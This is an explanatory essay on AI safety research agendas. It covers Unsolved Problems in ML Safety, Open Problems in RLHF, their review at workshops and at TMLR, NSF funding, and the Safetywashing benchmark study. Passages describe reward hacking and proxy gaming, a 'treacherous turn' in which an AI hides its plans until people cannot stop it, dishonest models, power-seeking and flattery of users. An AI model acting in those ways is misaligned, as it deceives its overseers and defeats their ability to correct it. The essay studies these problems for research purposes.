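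Alignment concerns a system's goals. Designers usually give a system a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as clicks in place of enjoyment. Proxy gaming means exploiting a flawed proxy, and is much the same as reward hacking.

The fourth area, first called External Safety and later renamed Systemic Safety, applies machine learning to a system's surroundings, including the software it runs on and the institutions that control it. *Unsolved Problems* points out that nuclear weapons were dependable during the Cold War, yet misunderstandings between governments brought the world close to catastrophe several times. Including institutions partly answers Raji and Dobbe's objection that *Concrete Problems* ignored organisations. But the remedies are still technical, such as models that help leaders forecast events, because the authors expected most of their readers to be technical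 researchers.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* describes itself as a revised and expanded version of the 2016 list. Distributional shift, reward hacking and side effects reappear under broader headings, while scalable oversight and safe exploration no longer have their own headings. It adds backdoors and the unexpected abilities of large models.

### How a worry becomes a benchmark

Almost every problem has a paragraph headed "Motivation", which explains the danger, followed by one or more headed "Directions", which suggest research. Anomaly detection is an example of how the paper moves from a danger to suggested research.

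"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" motivates anomaly detection with the example of nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, whose operators have been relatively good at avoiding catastrophes, partly because they watch for early signs of trouble. Future AI systems may need similar care, and an anomaly detector could warn operators about unfamiliar inputs or events. It could also catch misuse. People who want to use an AI system for cyberattacks or weapons research have a reason to try new methods, since operators can more easily recognise and block familiar ones.

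*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* calls for detectors with high recall, the share of anomalies they catch, and a low false alarm rate, the share of normal inputs they wrongly flag. If false alarms are too frequent, operators will suffer from alarm fatigue and stop paying attention. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are anomalous. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate catches 90 anomalies but also flags 495 of the 9,900 normal inputs, so only 15% of its alarms are real. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.5% at the same recall raises that share to about 64%.

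The directions connect these requirements to existing research. Machine learning researchers already studied how to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data, but the paper notes that detectors for large-scale images could not reliably identify random noise as anomalous. Hendrycks (2021) showed a similar failure in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, a blog summary for machine learning readers. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, confidently assigned one of its classes to an image that belonged to none of them.

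Anomaly detection is easy to benchmark. Researchers mix photographs from the known classes with images from elsewhere, have the detector score each one, and count how many foreign images it catches at a fixed false alarm rate. The classifier's own confidence can serve as a baseline, which Hendrycks helped establish in a 2017 paper that the agenda cites. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also calls for further work, including detectors for malware and biological threats, and methods that explain where an anomaly came from or whether it matters.

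Testing a detector on photographs leaves out part of the problem it would face in a power plant. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" warns that malicious users may use machine learning to evade detection, but a fixed set of images contains no opponent who adapts. A team could make excellent progress on the benchmark and still have a detector that a determined attacker would fool.

Proxy gaming shows another way to recruit researchers. If a neural network has learned to judge how good an outcome is, a second network trained to maximise this judgement is rewarded for finding and exploiting the first one's errors. An attacker who alters a picture to fool a classifier exploits the same kind of error. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" therefore recommends making learned reward functions resistant to adversarial attacks and regularly testing them for loopholes. Researchers who already worked on such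 attacks could contribute to alignment without learning a new field.

Other problems are harder to treat this way. Value clarification is the problem of building AI systems that can reason about what people ought to want. As a first step, the authors suggest a system that scores highly in a philosophy olympiad. The olympiad would give a numerical score, but a high one would be weak evidence of sound moral judgement. The research directions are also generally less specific than the "Potential Experiments" of 2016, and many only name a type of method or dataset that researchers could create.

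### Writing for readers who dislike talk of extinction

Hendrycks explained the paper's style in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and thought the field should take AI at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants. He argued that agendas dealing only with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual tasks, could not attract that many people, because such research was "a nonstarter" for most academics and many industry researchers.

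"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" therefore avoids terms such as "AGI". It only hints at existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential, or refers to "permanent catastrophe". Hendrycks planned to win readers over with interesting problems instead of philosophical arguments, and to make safety work prestigious. He left out a long explanation of why anomaly detection is indispensable against engineered microorganisms and deceptive AI, though he would have enjoyed writing it.

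The intended audience also affected the choice of problems. Most machine learning researchers studied deep learning and did not use reinforcement learning, so "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" does not frame every problem in terms of an agent and its rewards. Hendrycks thought researchers could often study the relevant problems better outside gridworlds like those of Leike and colleagues. The paper also lists narrower tasks, such as making models honest, instead of calling broadly for "interpretability", the study of what happens inside a model.

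He had started collecting ideas five years earlier, and needed about a year to reorient himself after GPT-3. When he asked well-informed researchers for comments, they often made opposite suggestions. Some considered certain alignment problems unimportant that others considered the most critical. In response, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" included most research directions, so a problem's presence on its broad list is weak evidence of agreement that the problem matters.

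The appendix sets out priorities more explicitly, rating each problem from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, use these criteria to choose between causes. Anomaly detection gets three for importance and tractability and two for neglectedness. Adversarial robustness gets one for neglectedness, the rating given to topics among the ten most researched at leading conferences. Value clarification is highly neglected but gets the lowest rating for tractability. The paper calls these ratings a rough sketch and reports no survey or formal method behind them.

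They also propose that the community train people who can put safety measures into practice, build a research field, establish standards, and form partnerships between universities, industry and government. The importance scale reveals more of their concerns than the main text does. A problem earns three points if progress on it would directly reduce the risk of the "more plausible permanent catastrophes".

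The authors had good reason to be careful. In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, quoted DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg recalling that researchers used to roll their eyes and walk away when he mentioned AGI. Legg added that fewer did so every year, so by 2021 the authors may have been more cautious than they needed to be. A stronger defence is that the problems also matter for reasons unrelated to extinction. A hospital needs to know when its diagnostic software meets an unfamiliar case, whether or not its managers worry about extinction. Readers who accept that reason are not misled about the value of the work.

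Readers of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* may still misunderstand what it is meant to achieve. In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author revisited its list of problems from the perspective of existential risk, in the fifth post of a series called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They wrote that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

The agenda and the post give different reasons for working on honesty. The agenda's stated reason is that honest models give human monitors a more accurate impression of what the models believe. The post adds the danger of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system hides its plans until people can no longer stop it. The post also distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. A model that repeats a common myth because it has learned nothing better is untruthful but honest, whereas a model that knows the truth and says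 something else is dishonest. Only dishonesty would help an AI system hide a plan. The agenda includes the idea that models should assert only what they believe, but it recommends work on both failures under one heading, so a researcher who knew only its stated motivation might reasonably spend years on models that repeat myths.

The different audience may also have affected which problems the agenda included. The agenda mentions power-seeking in only one sentence, about unintended goals. In the post, preventing AI systems from gaining more power than they need is a separate research area, with top ratings for importance and neglectedness. The authors could have changed their minds in the months between, but justifying this area at length would have been hard without discussing the loss of human control.

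The post also lists criticisms of each area, for instance that honesty studies goad models into lying in contrived situations. The agenda lists no criticisms, although they would have helped a sceptical reader judge the proposals and would not have required mentioning extinction.

The charge of concealment is only partly fair, because Hendrycks explained his reasons publicly in the Alignment Newsletter. But the newsletter was read by people already interested in AI safety, and a machine learning researcher who found the paper on arXiv would have had to look elsewhere for the full argument.

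### The NeurIPS workshop

A year after the paper appeared, the organisers of a workshop took the opposite approach. In their announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, they said the workshop was, to their knowledge, the first at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risk. The 2019 ICLR workshop had apparently not emphasised it.

The new workshop's organisers asked for papers on robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, topics taken directly from the agenda, and recommended *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* as background. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with existing arguments about it. The agenda had attracted researchers with technical problems but left existential risk, the reason for working on them,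 implicit.

The organisers do not seem to have published how many papers they received or accepted, so it is hard to tell how selective the workshop was or how much new work it attracted. The prizes make the amount of new work even harder to judge, because they may have led some authors to add a discussion of existential risk to research they would have done anyway.

Workshop papers also go through a different review process from conference papers. The conference decides which workshops to host, and each workshop's organisers then choose the papers. NeurIPS accepted 63 of 106 workshop proposals in 2022 (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*). It accepted the ML safety workshop among them, without judging any of the workshop's papers.

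Another workshop at the same conference, TSRML (2022), on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning, used double-blind review and recommended papers of at most six pages. The submission deadline was 5 October and authors got decisions on 23 October. Those 18 days are about half the time ICLR gives its reviewers alone. TSRML hosted accepted papers on its website but treated them as non-archival, so authors could usually submit the same work to a conference later.

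Acceptance at such a workshop shows that a few reviewers found a paper relevant and worth discussing. It does not show that the results would pass review at the main conference, and some reviewers give it no weight, as in ICLR's sample rejection. Such workshops still give young researchers a deadline, an audience and comments on unfinished work. The agenda provided the workshop's list of topics, but other people wrote the papers, so their acceptance did not certify the agenda.

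### Prizes, teaching and public money

Several of the agenda's suggestions became competitions. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposed using machine learning to forecast political and economic events, and testing models on past events using only information available beforehand. The ML Safety Newsletter later announced a forecasting competition with $625,000 in prizes, including $100,000 for a warm-up round that ended in February 2023. The agenda also called for models that can tell clear-cut moral situations from contentious ones. A second competition offered $100,000 for better estimates of moral uncertainty, on the reasoning that a system that recognises an ambiguous case can proceed cautiously or ask a person to intervene.

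Another contest, the Center for AI Safety's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, rewarded ideas for new benchmarks instead of high scores. The organisers complained that the field lacked good benchmarks and offered between $50,000 and $100,000 for each winning idea, up to a total of $500,000. Entrants had until August 2023 to submit an idea and did not need to have built the benchmark. The organisers used the agenda's categories but stated openly that the contest's ultimate purpose was to reduce existential risk.

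The Center for AI Safety also produced an online course on ML safety, taught by Hendrycks. He also wrote AI Safety Book, a textbook that cites the agenda in *Single Agent Safety*, its chapter on the risks of individual AI systems. The course and the book have brought the problems to new readers, but they are little evidence of whether teachers other than Hendrycks found the agenda useful.

The agenda's most important influence outside Hendrycks's own circle may have been on the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the academic research in the United States. In February 2023, the NSF invited proposals for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a programme on safe systems that contain machine learning. The programme offered $20 million over two years for about 18 projects, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a related foundation. Parts of the call for proposals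 closely resemble the agenda.

| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | NSF's call for proposals |
|---|---|
| Systems "are rapidly increasing in size, are acquiring new capabilities" | Systems "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities" |
| Research should look beyond "accuracy, speed, and scalability" | Safety takes more than "accuracy, efficiency, and scalability" |
| Developers test systems "pointwise using specific cases" | Developers evaluate systems "pointwise with respect to a fixed test set" |

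Both texts also discuss extreme events, monitoring for anomalies and "unknown unknowns". There are so many parallels that whoever wrote the call had probably read the agenda. The wording can't show who drafted the call, or whether the NSF would have launched a similar programme without the agenda. Open Philanthropy is a plausible link between the two. It promoted the 2016 agenda, supported Hendrycks with a fellowship while he worked on the new one, and recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF for the programme.

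The programme, which the agenda may have helped to inspire, differs from it in two ways. It excludes research on defending systems against adversaries, to which the agenda devotes a whole problem. It also requires rigorous evidence, which the agenda, a paper without experiments, did not provide. Every applicant had to define safety precisely, state the conditions under which it would hold and explain how to validate the result. The NSF returned proposals for its larger grants, worth up to $1.5 million, without review if they did not include experiments on a real system.

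NSF later announced $10.9 million for a first group of projects. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on the programme's field, still attributes the programme's launch to the need for robustness and monitoring as well as accuracy, efficiency and scalability.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

The NSF's call also ruled out projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks. The agenda had made a similar distinction in its stated focus on cases where greater capabilities could reduce safety or where the problems were likely to grow harder. Neither document gave researchers a way to measure the difference.

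A group that included Hendrycks proposed one in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which asked whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety really measure a model's general capability. If they do, a company could train a larger model, watch its safety scores rise and advertise the result as safety research, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

Ren and colleagues first gave each language model a capability score. They collected results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including school mathematics and medical questions, and arranged them in a table B with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Principal component analysis then found PC1, the set of weights that captures as much as possible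 of the variation between models in a single number. The capability score of model i is its weighted total:

capability score of model i = (B · PC1) of model i.

For 26 chat models, this one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in results. The larger Mixtral model scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored -7.56.

The researchers then compared the ranking of the models by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, the formula is

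correlation = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² - 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models have the same order on both lists, except that the third and fourth swap places. Two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so the correlation is 1 - 12/120, or 90%. A correlation near zero means that the safety ranking has little to do with capability, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse.

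Ren and colleagues used the average correlation between capability benchmarks, 67.5%, as a reference for what counts as high, and called anything below 40% low. They reported detailed results for two common measures of alignment, both based on which answers people prefer. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversation questions, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, had a 62.1% correlation. Correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%.

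By the study's measure, MT-Bench therefore follows capability more closely than the average capability benchmark does, and Chatbot Arena follows it slightly less closely than that average. This is not very surprising, since people tend to prefer answers from more capable assistants, but it means that a higher score on either benchmark is poor evidence of safer behaviour. The group also found high correlations with capability for many other safety benchmarks, though not all.

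Benchmark scores can correlate with capability because larger models solve the problem, or because the benchmark misses the part they leave unsolved, so these results don't show that alignment is unimportant. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. The models differ enormously in size, so capability can more easily dominate the ranking. Among models of similar capability, the same benchmark might still detect a real difference in safety.

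The two measures also differ from what the agenda proposed, which was models of wellbeing and fairness, and reward functions that resist gaming. The *Pragmatic AI Safety* post had already warned against training on ordinary task preferences because "humans prefer smarter models". The study therefore makes popular alignment scores weaker evidence of progress on the agenda's alignment section, but it does not refute the section itself.

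The study's broader criticism applies more directly to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The study sets out verbal arguments for and against working on alignment and machine ethics, and calls such arguments a "highly fragile and unreliable guide" to how a research area relates to general capabilities. The agenda's "Motivation" paragraphs consist of such arguments, as does its case that greater capabilities will not solve these problems. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability, and recommend that the creators of new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capabilities. An agenda can still argue from examples that a danger is serious, but on their view it takes measurements to show that a benchmark for that danger tracks anything beyond general capability.

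## Open Problems in RLHF (2023): an agenda reviewed by a journal

Casper and colleagues ran no experiments either, but they supported their list of problems largely with other people's measurements. Their agenda is narrower than the previous two because it covers only one training method, RLHF. The 32 authors posted it on arXiv in July 2023. A journal then reviewed and published it, which seems not to have happened with either earlier agenda.

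By 2023, RLHF had gone from a method for Atari games and simulated robots to the main way of adapting the most advanced language models to their users. Casper and colleagues wrote that despite RLHF's popularity, researchers had done relatively little public work to set out its flaws systematically.

### How RLHF trains a language model

RLHF starts with a model that has learned to predict text from the internet and can continue almost any passage, including a rude or false one. It then changes the model's behaviour in three steps, much as in the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

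In the first step, the developer collects feedback by asking people, called evaluators, to pick the better of two answers to the same question. In the second step, the developer uses these choices to train a network, called a reward model, to score answers. The training usually follows the same rule as in 2017.

In the third step, the developer optimises the policy, which is the language model. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method is affordable because no person has to judge these new answers.

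Developers usually penalise the policy for moving too far from the original model. Without this penalty, language models often learn to write nonsense. In a common version, an answer counts for

predicted reward − β × ln(p_new / p_old),

where p_new is the probability of the answer under the policy, p_old is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5 and a strange answer has a predicted reward of 5. If training has made this answer 1,000 times more likely, the penalty is 3.5 and the answer counts for only 1.5. A plainer answer with a reward of 3 that has become twice as likely loses 0.3 and counts for 2.7. Training now favours the plainer answer, although its predicted reward is lower.

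The steps of RLHF can run at the same time, but developers of language models often finish one before starting the next. The reward model then has to score answers unlike those it was trained on, because the policy moves towards whatever earns a high score. Developers can collect new comparisons, but collecting them too rarely makes the scores unreliable, and collecting them too often wastes much of the information in the old comparisons.

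### Tractable problems and fundamental limitations

Casper and colleagues sort the problems by the step in which they arise, with a further group for problems that come from training the reward model and the policy together. They also label each problem as tractable or fundamental, and explain the labels in an appendix. Better methods could solve a tractable problem within RLHF. They may also make a fundamental problem less severe, but avoiding it or compensating for it requires something other than RLHF.

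| Step | A tractable problem | A fundamental limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting feedback | Evaluators may see only part of the situation they judge | Richer kinds of feedback are harder to give |
| Fitting the reward model | Testing a reward model is difficult and expensive | One reward function cannot represent a diverse society |
| Optimising the policy | Training reduces the variety of the model's answers | A policy can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards |
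| Training both together | Errors in the reward model can build up | None listed |

"Open Problems in RLHF" classifies four of the five problems with the reward model as fundamental and four of the six problems with the policy as tractable. If these labels are right, better reinforcement learning algorithms will help, but they will not fix the larger difficulty of turning human judgements into a score.

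Testing the reward model is an example of what the paper calls a tractable problem. In a game with a known score, researchers can compare the learned rewards with the real ones. Nobody has such a score for good advice or a fair summary, so developers usually test a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and asking people to rate the policy's answers.

This procedure is expensive, and its results are hard to interpret, because a poor rating could be caused by the reward model, the algorithm, the size of the network or the amount of computing power used. The test also relies on human approval, as the training did. Suppose evaluators tend to miss mistakes in confidently written medical answers. The reward model will learn to score such answers highly, and the policy will produce more of them. The people who run the final test will miss the same kind of mistakes, so the flawed reward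 model will pass.

Casper and colleagues illustrate one fundamental limitation with a numerical example. An evaluator always recognises that actions of type A are worth 1. The evaluator values actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their value in the other 60% and judges them to be worth 0. The evaluator therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons, even though the evaluator's judgements of B average 0.4 × 10 = 4, four times the value of A.

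A reward model that fits these choices will score A above B. Under the rule from the 2017 experiments, a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of A. More comparisons would only make the estimate of this gap more precise. They would not record that B is sometimes worth ten times as much as A, because the evaluator says only which is better. Training on comparisons therefore tends to produce policies that do well in the median case, which may not be the policies with the best average.

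Asking evaluators for numerical scores would put B ahead in this example. But people find scores harder to give than choices, use the scale inconsistently and disagree more with one another. Researchers have also let evaluators use a slider to show how strongly they prefer an answer, which requires a more complicated model of each evaluator. The paper classes the trade-off between rich feedback and cheap feedback as fundamental. This is a weaker sense of "fundamental" than the title suggests, because a developer who paid for careful scores could avoid the error with A and B while still using RLHF.

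Other labels are open to question because the problems extend well beyond RLHF. A policy trained with RLHF can learn the wrong goal because conditions in use differ from those in training, but so can systems trained by other methods. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that many of the problems they list are not unique to RLHF. They recommend combining safety measures with different weaknesses, so that one catches what another misses, but admit that such combinations may be hard to find because other methods share many of the same problems.

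### Evidence from 250 papers

Casper and colleagues surveyed more than 250 papers. They argue that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and cite three teams that measured how often evaluators agreed with each other or with the researchers. Agreement rates ranged from 63% to 77%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

People may disagree because some are careless or because they want different things, and an agreement rate cannot distinguish the two. The paper therefore also cites an experiment in which people's feedback fell into distinct clusters, which random mistakes would not produce. Standard RLHF still treats disagreement as noise. If 70 of 100 evaluators like short answers and 30 like long ones, the reward model learns to favour short answers for everyone.

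The agenda supports its claims about reward hacking with both experiments and proofs. Pan and colleagues found in a set of test environments that reward hacking becomes more likely as agents become more capable. Skalse and colleagues proved that very few imperfect rewards are safe from it in complex environments, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that it is the expected outcome under mild conditions. Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote the agenda, so not all of this evidence comes from outsiders.

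"Open Problems in RLHF" uses a published result to explain why the loss of variety is a difficult problem. OpenAI had found that RLHF made GPT-4 less well calibrated when it answered questions. A model that is 90% sure the answer is yes should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" once. But variety is desirable in other cases, such as when a model invents characters, who should not all be men. Restoring variety in every case would therefore cause new errors.

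Some claims have thinner support. Casper and colleagues list agents' tendency to seek power as a fundamental problem and cite theoretical work on it. For example, they suggest that a chatbot has an incentive to steer people away from difficult subjects, but they cite no experiment in which one did so. They do cite a study of models that tell users what they want to hear, but flattery is a much milder form of influence than the word "power" implies.

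Results cited from separate studies are also hard to combine. For example, developers can save money by having an AI system provide some of the feedback, but three studies found that such feedback disagreed with human judgements in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases. The highest figure comes from an earlier paper led by Casper. The rate depends on the task, so nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the AI systems without an experiment that held the task fixed.

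The proposed remedies also rely on the literature. Evaluators could mark the sentence that is wrong instead of judging a whole answer, or check each step of a mathematical solution. A reward model could represent several groups of people separately. The agenda describes what is known about each technique and where more work would help, but it does not specify experiments as the "Potential Experiments" of 2016 did, so a researcher would still have to choose the task, the baseline and the measure of success.

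The last part of the agenda addresses companies and governments. It asks companies that use RLHF in high-stakes systems to disclose, at least to auditors, how they chose and trained evaluators, what kind of feedback they collected, how they handled disagreement and what happened when testers tried to make the system fail. The argument for openness would apply to any training method, but several of these items are specific to RLHF. Casper and colleagues also want fair treatment for evaluators, and cite reports that OpenAI had Kenyan workers do distressing work for less than $2 an hour.

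### TMLR's two questions

TMLR began accepting submissions in March 2022. According to its *Acceptance Criteria*, editors accept a paper if "accurate and convincing evidence" supports the claims and if some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings and could follow them. The same document says the first condition is more important.

When a paper's claims go beyond its evidence, reviewers often ask for more experiments. TMLR says authors can instead "adjust (reduce) their claims", and an agenda paper can always do this. Suppose a draft claimed that RLHF makes language models overconfident. A reviewer could fairly object that nobody has shown this for language models in general. The authors could revise the claim to say that OpenAI found worse calibration in GPT-4 on one kind of task, which is close to what the published paper says. The citation fully supports this smaller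 claim, which is still a reason to study the problem.

Reducing claims works best when the claim is that a problem exists, since one good example can establish it. The word "fundamental" is harder to defend because it covers every possible version of RLHF, including versions nobody has tried. The example of A and B needs only arithmetic. For the claim about diverse societies, Casper and colleagues can cite a proof that yes-or-no preferences, without further context, cannot recover a mixture of different reward functions. In other cases the label "fundamental" depends on their judgement, and a strict reviewer could reasonably have asked them to soften it.

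The second question, whether anyone would be interested, also suits agenda papers. Reviewers who are unsure should assume that someone would be. They are not allowed to reject a paper because it fails to beat the best score on a benchmark or because its method is not new enough. TMLR avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel" in its criteria. Editors judge a paper's likely influence separately, when they award certificates to some of the accepted papers.

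These criteria still exclude a good deal. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, editors should reject bold statements without empirical or rigorous evidence, so an agenda that consisted of warnings and thought experiments might fail. The Casper paper had a large experimental literature to cite. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had less to cite on some of its problems in 2016 and might have had to reduce its claims further.

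TMLR accepts a much larger share of papers than the leading conferences do. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives an acceptance rate of 69% for 2024, or 51% counting papers that authors withdrew or editors rejected without review. The rates for 2023 were 66% and 50%, compared with 27% for ICLR in 2026. The comparison is rough, since the journal and the conference attract different submissions and apply different criteria. But acceptance by TMLR is mainly evidence that a paper's claims are sound, and only weak evidence that the problems it raises matter.

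### Surveys that suggest new problems

TMLR invites surveys, provided they "draw new connections, highlight trends, and suggest new problems in an area". The last requirement is close to the definition of an agenda paper, and it lets authors submit a list of open problems without arguing that machine learning needs a new category of publication.

An accepted survey can receive a Survey Certification if it is exceptionally thorough or insightful. Reviewers may recommend the certification, an action editor nominates the paper, and at least one editor-in-chief must approve. Cho and colleagues report 14 such certifications in 2023 and 28 in 2024.

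| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published by TMLR | 550 | 908 |
| Survey Certifications | 14 | 28 |
| Certificates per 100 papers | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The number of certificates doubled, mostly because the journal grew. The figures also leave out surveys that TMLR published without a certificate, so they do not show how many surveys it accepts or what share of submitted surveys it rejects.

"Open Problems in RLHF" received a Survey Certification from TMLR. The journal's notice announcing this listed five newly accepted papers, including one other with the same certification, which was about methods for detecting text written by AI. Of the other three, one reproduced and improved an earlier method for designing molecules, one was mainly theoretical, and one proposed a way to make image classifiers more robust. A reader of the notice would have seen a paper without experiments as an ordinary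 part of the journal's output.

### From a preprint to a conference poster

TMLR's procedure resembles conference review but has no common deadline. An action editor, similar to a conference's area chair, appoints at least three reviewers. They have two weeks to review a paper, or four if its main text is longer than 12 pages. Each reviewer answers the two questions, lists the changes they want and marks which are essential for acceptance. Anyone can then read the reviews and the authors' replies on OpenReview, a peer-review website. After the discussion, the action editor accepts the paper, accepts it subject to minor revisions, or rejects it.

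ETH Zurich's research archive dates the journal version of the RLHF agenda by Casper and colleagues to December 2023, five months after the preprint. The public catalogue records do not include the submission date or the exact day of acceptance. They also omit the reviewers' requests and any resulting changes, so it is unclear whether any reviewer asked for an experiment.

The review probably took a normal amount of time. In 2024, the median time from submission to decision for TMLR's long papers was 113 days, according to Cho and colleagues, which would fit a submission soon after the preprint. The abstracts of the two versions differ by one word. The arXiv version recommends a "multi-faceted" approach to safer AI, and Casper and colleagues' journal version recommends a "multi-layered" one. The new word fits the paper's advice to combine several safety measures, but the change doesn't show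 who suggested it.

The paper then reached the ICLR 2024 conference by an unusual route. In October 2023, the conference's organisers and the editors of TMLR invited some of the journal's authors to present posters there. The announcement by Yue, Chaudhuri and colleagues, *Authors of TMLR publications with Featured and Outstanding Certifications at ICLR 2024*, restricted the offer to papers with a Featured Certification, which is for very high quality, or an Outstanding Certification, the journal's equivalent of a best paper award. A Survey Certification alone did not qualify a paper.

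ICLR planned to invite about 100 TMLR papers to its 2025 meeting. The organisers considered certificates, reviews, reviewers' scores, and action editors' opinions on whether each paper was suitable for the conference. A paper had to have come out no more than two years before the meeting and could not have been presented at an earlier ICLR or a similar conference. Cho and colleagues report that 75 papers were eventually selected.

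"Open Problems in RLHF" is on the list of posters for ICLR 2025, which took place in April 2025, about 16 months after the journal version. It is unclear which of the signals earned the paper its invitation. The selection relied on the judgement of TMLR's editors and reviewers, so the paper did not compete with that year's submissions under the conference's own review, as "ICLR 2025" next to its title might suggest.

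In October 2025, TMLR joined a larger scheme that lets journal papers appear at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Its reviewers and action editors now say whether each paper belongs at one of these conferences. An agenda paper in TMLR can therefore reach a conference audience without going through the main track or the newer position paper tracks.

### Two later agendas

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) is the best test of whether an agenda needs a topic as popular as RLHF, or lenient reviewers, to get through journal review. It has 42 authors and is broader than the RLHF agenda, with 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. The challenges are grouped into the scientific understanding of language models, the methods for developing and deploying them, and their relations with society.

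One of the challenges concerns in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from its instructions. For example, if a user defines three invented words, the model can often write a sentence using all of them, even though its network has not changed. Anwar and colleagues call this ability a black box, meaning that researchers can observe what it does but do not understand how it works. This matters for safety because developers cannot test in advance everything that users might teach a model this way.

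In a forum post with the same title as the paper by Anwar and colleagues, Krueger (2024) described it as a "comprehensive research agenda". He credited most of the work to Usman Anwar, a second-year doctoral student who had conceived and led the project. The paper links to its reviews on OpenReview, as TMLR requires of papers it publishes, and Princeton University lists it as a peer-reviewed journal article. Another long agenda without a main experiment had thus passed review within about a year.

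The second paper's success is not fully independent of the first's, because at least five people, among them Anwar, Casper and Krueger, co-wrote both. They already knew how to prepare an agenda for journal review and had seen one succeed. The evidence would be stronger if a group without that experience had done the same.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) covers a field that tries to explain how neural networks work by examining their internal parts. A basic problem is how to divide a network into parts that a person can understand. Individual neurons, the obvious choice, are units that become more or less active depending on the input. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so a label such as "the neuron for French" can be badly misleading.

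The paper has 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profits, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two of them, Casper and Eric Michaud, had also worked on the RLHF agenda. It was a preprint in January 2025, and its later review history is less clear than the 2024 paper's. On its own, it shows that large groups of researchers still thought such lists were worth writing.

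### From the list to the laboratory

Researchers have since run experiments on several of the problems in the RLHF agenda, including how to evaluate reward models. RM-Bench, a benchmark by Liu, Yao and colleagues, tests whether a reward model can recognise small but important differences between two answers without being misled by their style. Because the researchers already know which answer is correct, they avoid much of the expense and uncertainty of training a policy and judging the reward model by the results.

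dblp's *13th ICLR 2025* (2025), a bibliography's record of that meeting, lists RM-Bench among the papers that the conference selected for a talk. The agenda was a poster at the same meeting. The two papers illustrate the division of labour that agenda authors hope for, in which one group describes a problem and another turns it into a task with a score. But the need for better tests was widely apparent to people who built reward models, and the overlap in subject does not show that the agenda prompted the benchmark.

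Reward hacking, which Casper and colleagues class as a fundamental problem, has also been studied in more controlled settings. In Çağatan and Zhao's 2026 text gridworlds, training raised the visible reward but not the hidden score. This supports the agenda's claim that optimising an imperfect measure can fail to advance the real goal. However, Çağatan and Zhao wrote the visible reward themselves, so the result concerns imperfect rewards in general and does not test a reward model trained on human choices.

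A common complaint about papers of this kind is that they present a long list of problems, with many authors, without establishing which matter most. The two labels in the RLHF agenda do not settle this, because they indicate only whether better RLHF could solve a problem, and a tractable problem may be trivial or urgent. A funder with money for three projects could find the options in the paper but would have to look elsewhere for advice on choosing among them.

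Large groups have a reason to leave problems unranked, since 32 people can agree more easily that a problem belongs on a list than on where it should rank. Even a short account of an agenda can include claims that some of its authors don't accept. Krueger noted that only he and Anwar had written the forum post about their paper and that it might not reflect their coauthors' views. Hendrycks had encountered similar disagreement when he asked experts to comment on his agenda.

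TMLR's first question, whether the evidence supports the claims, gives authors another reason not to rank the problems. Saying that one problem is more important than another is a further claim, and supporting it would require evidence of how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. Few of the cited experiments measure either. Authors can safely omit the ranking, since the journal allows them to claim less and does not require them to set priorities.

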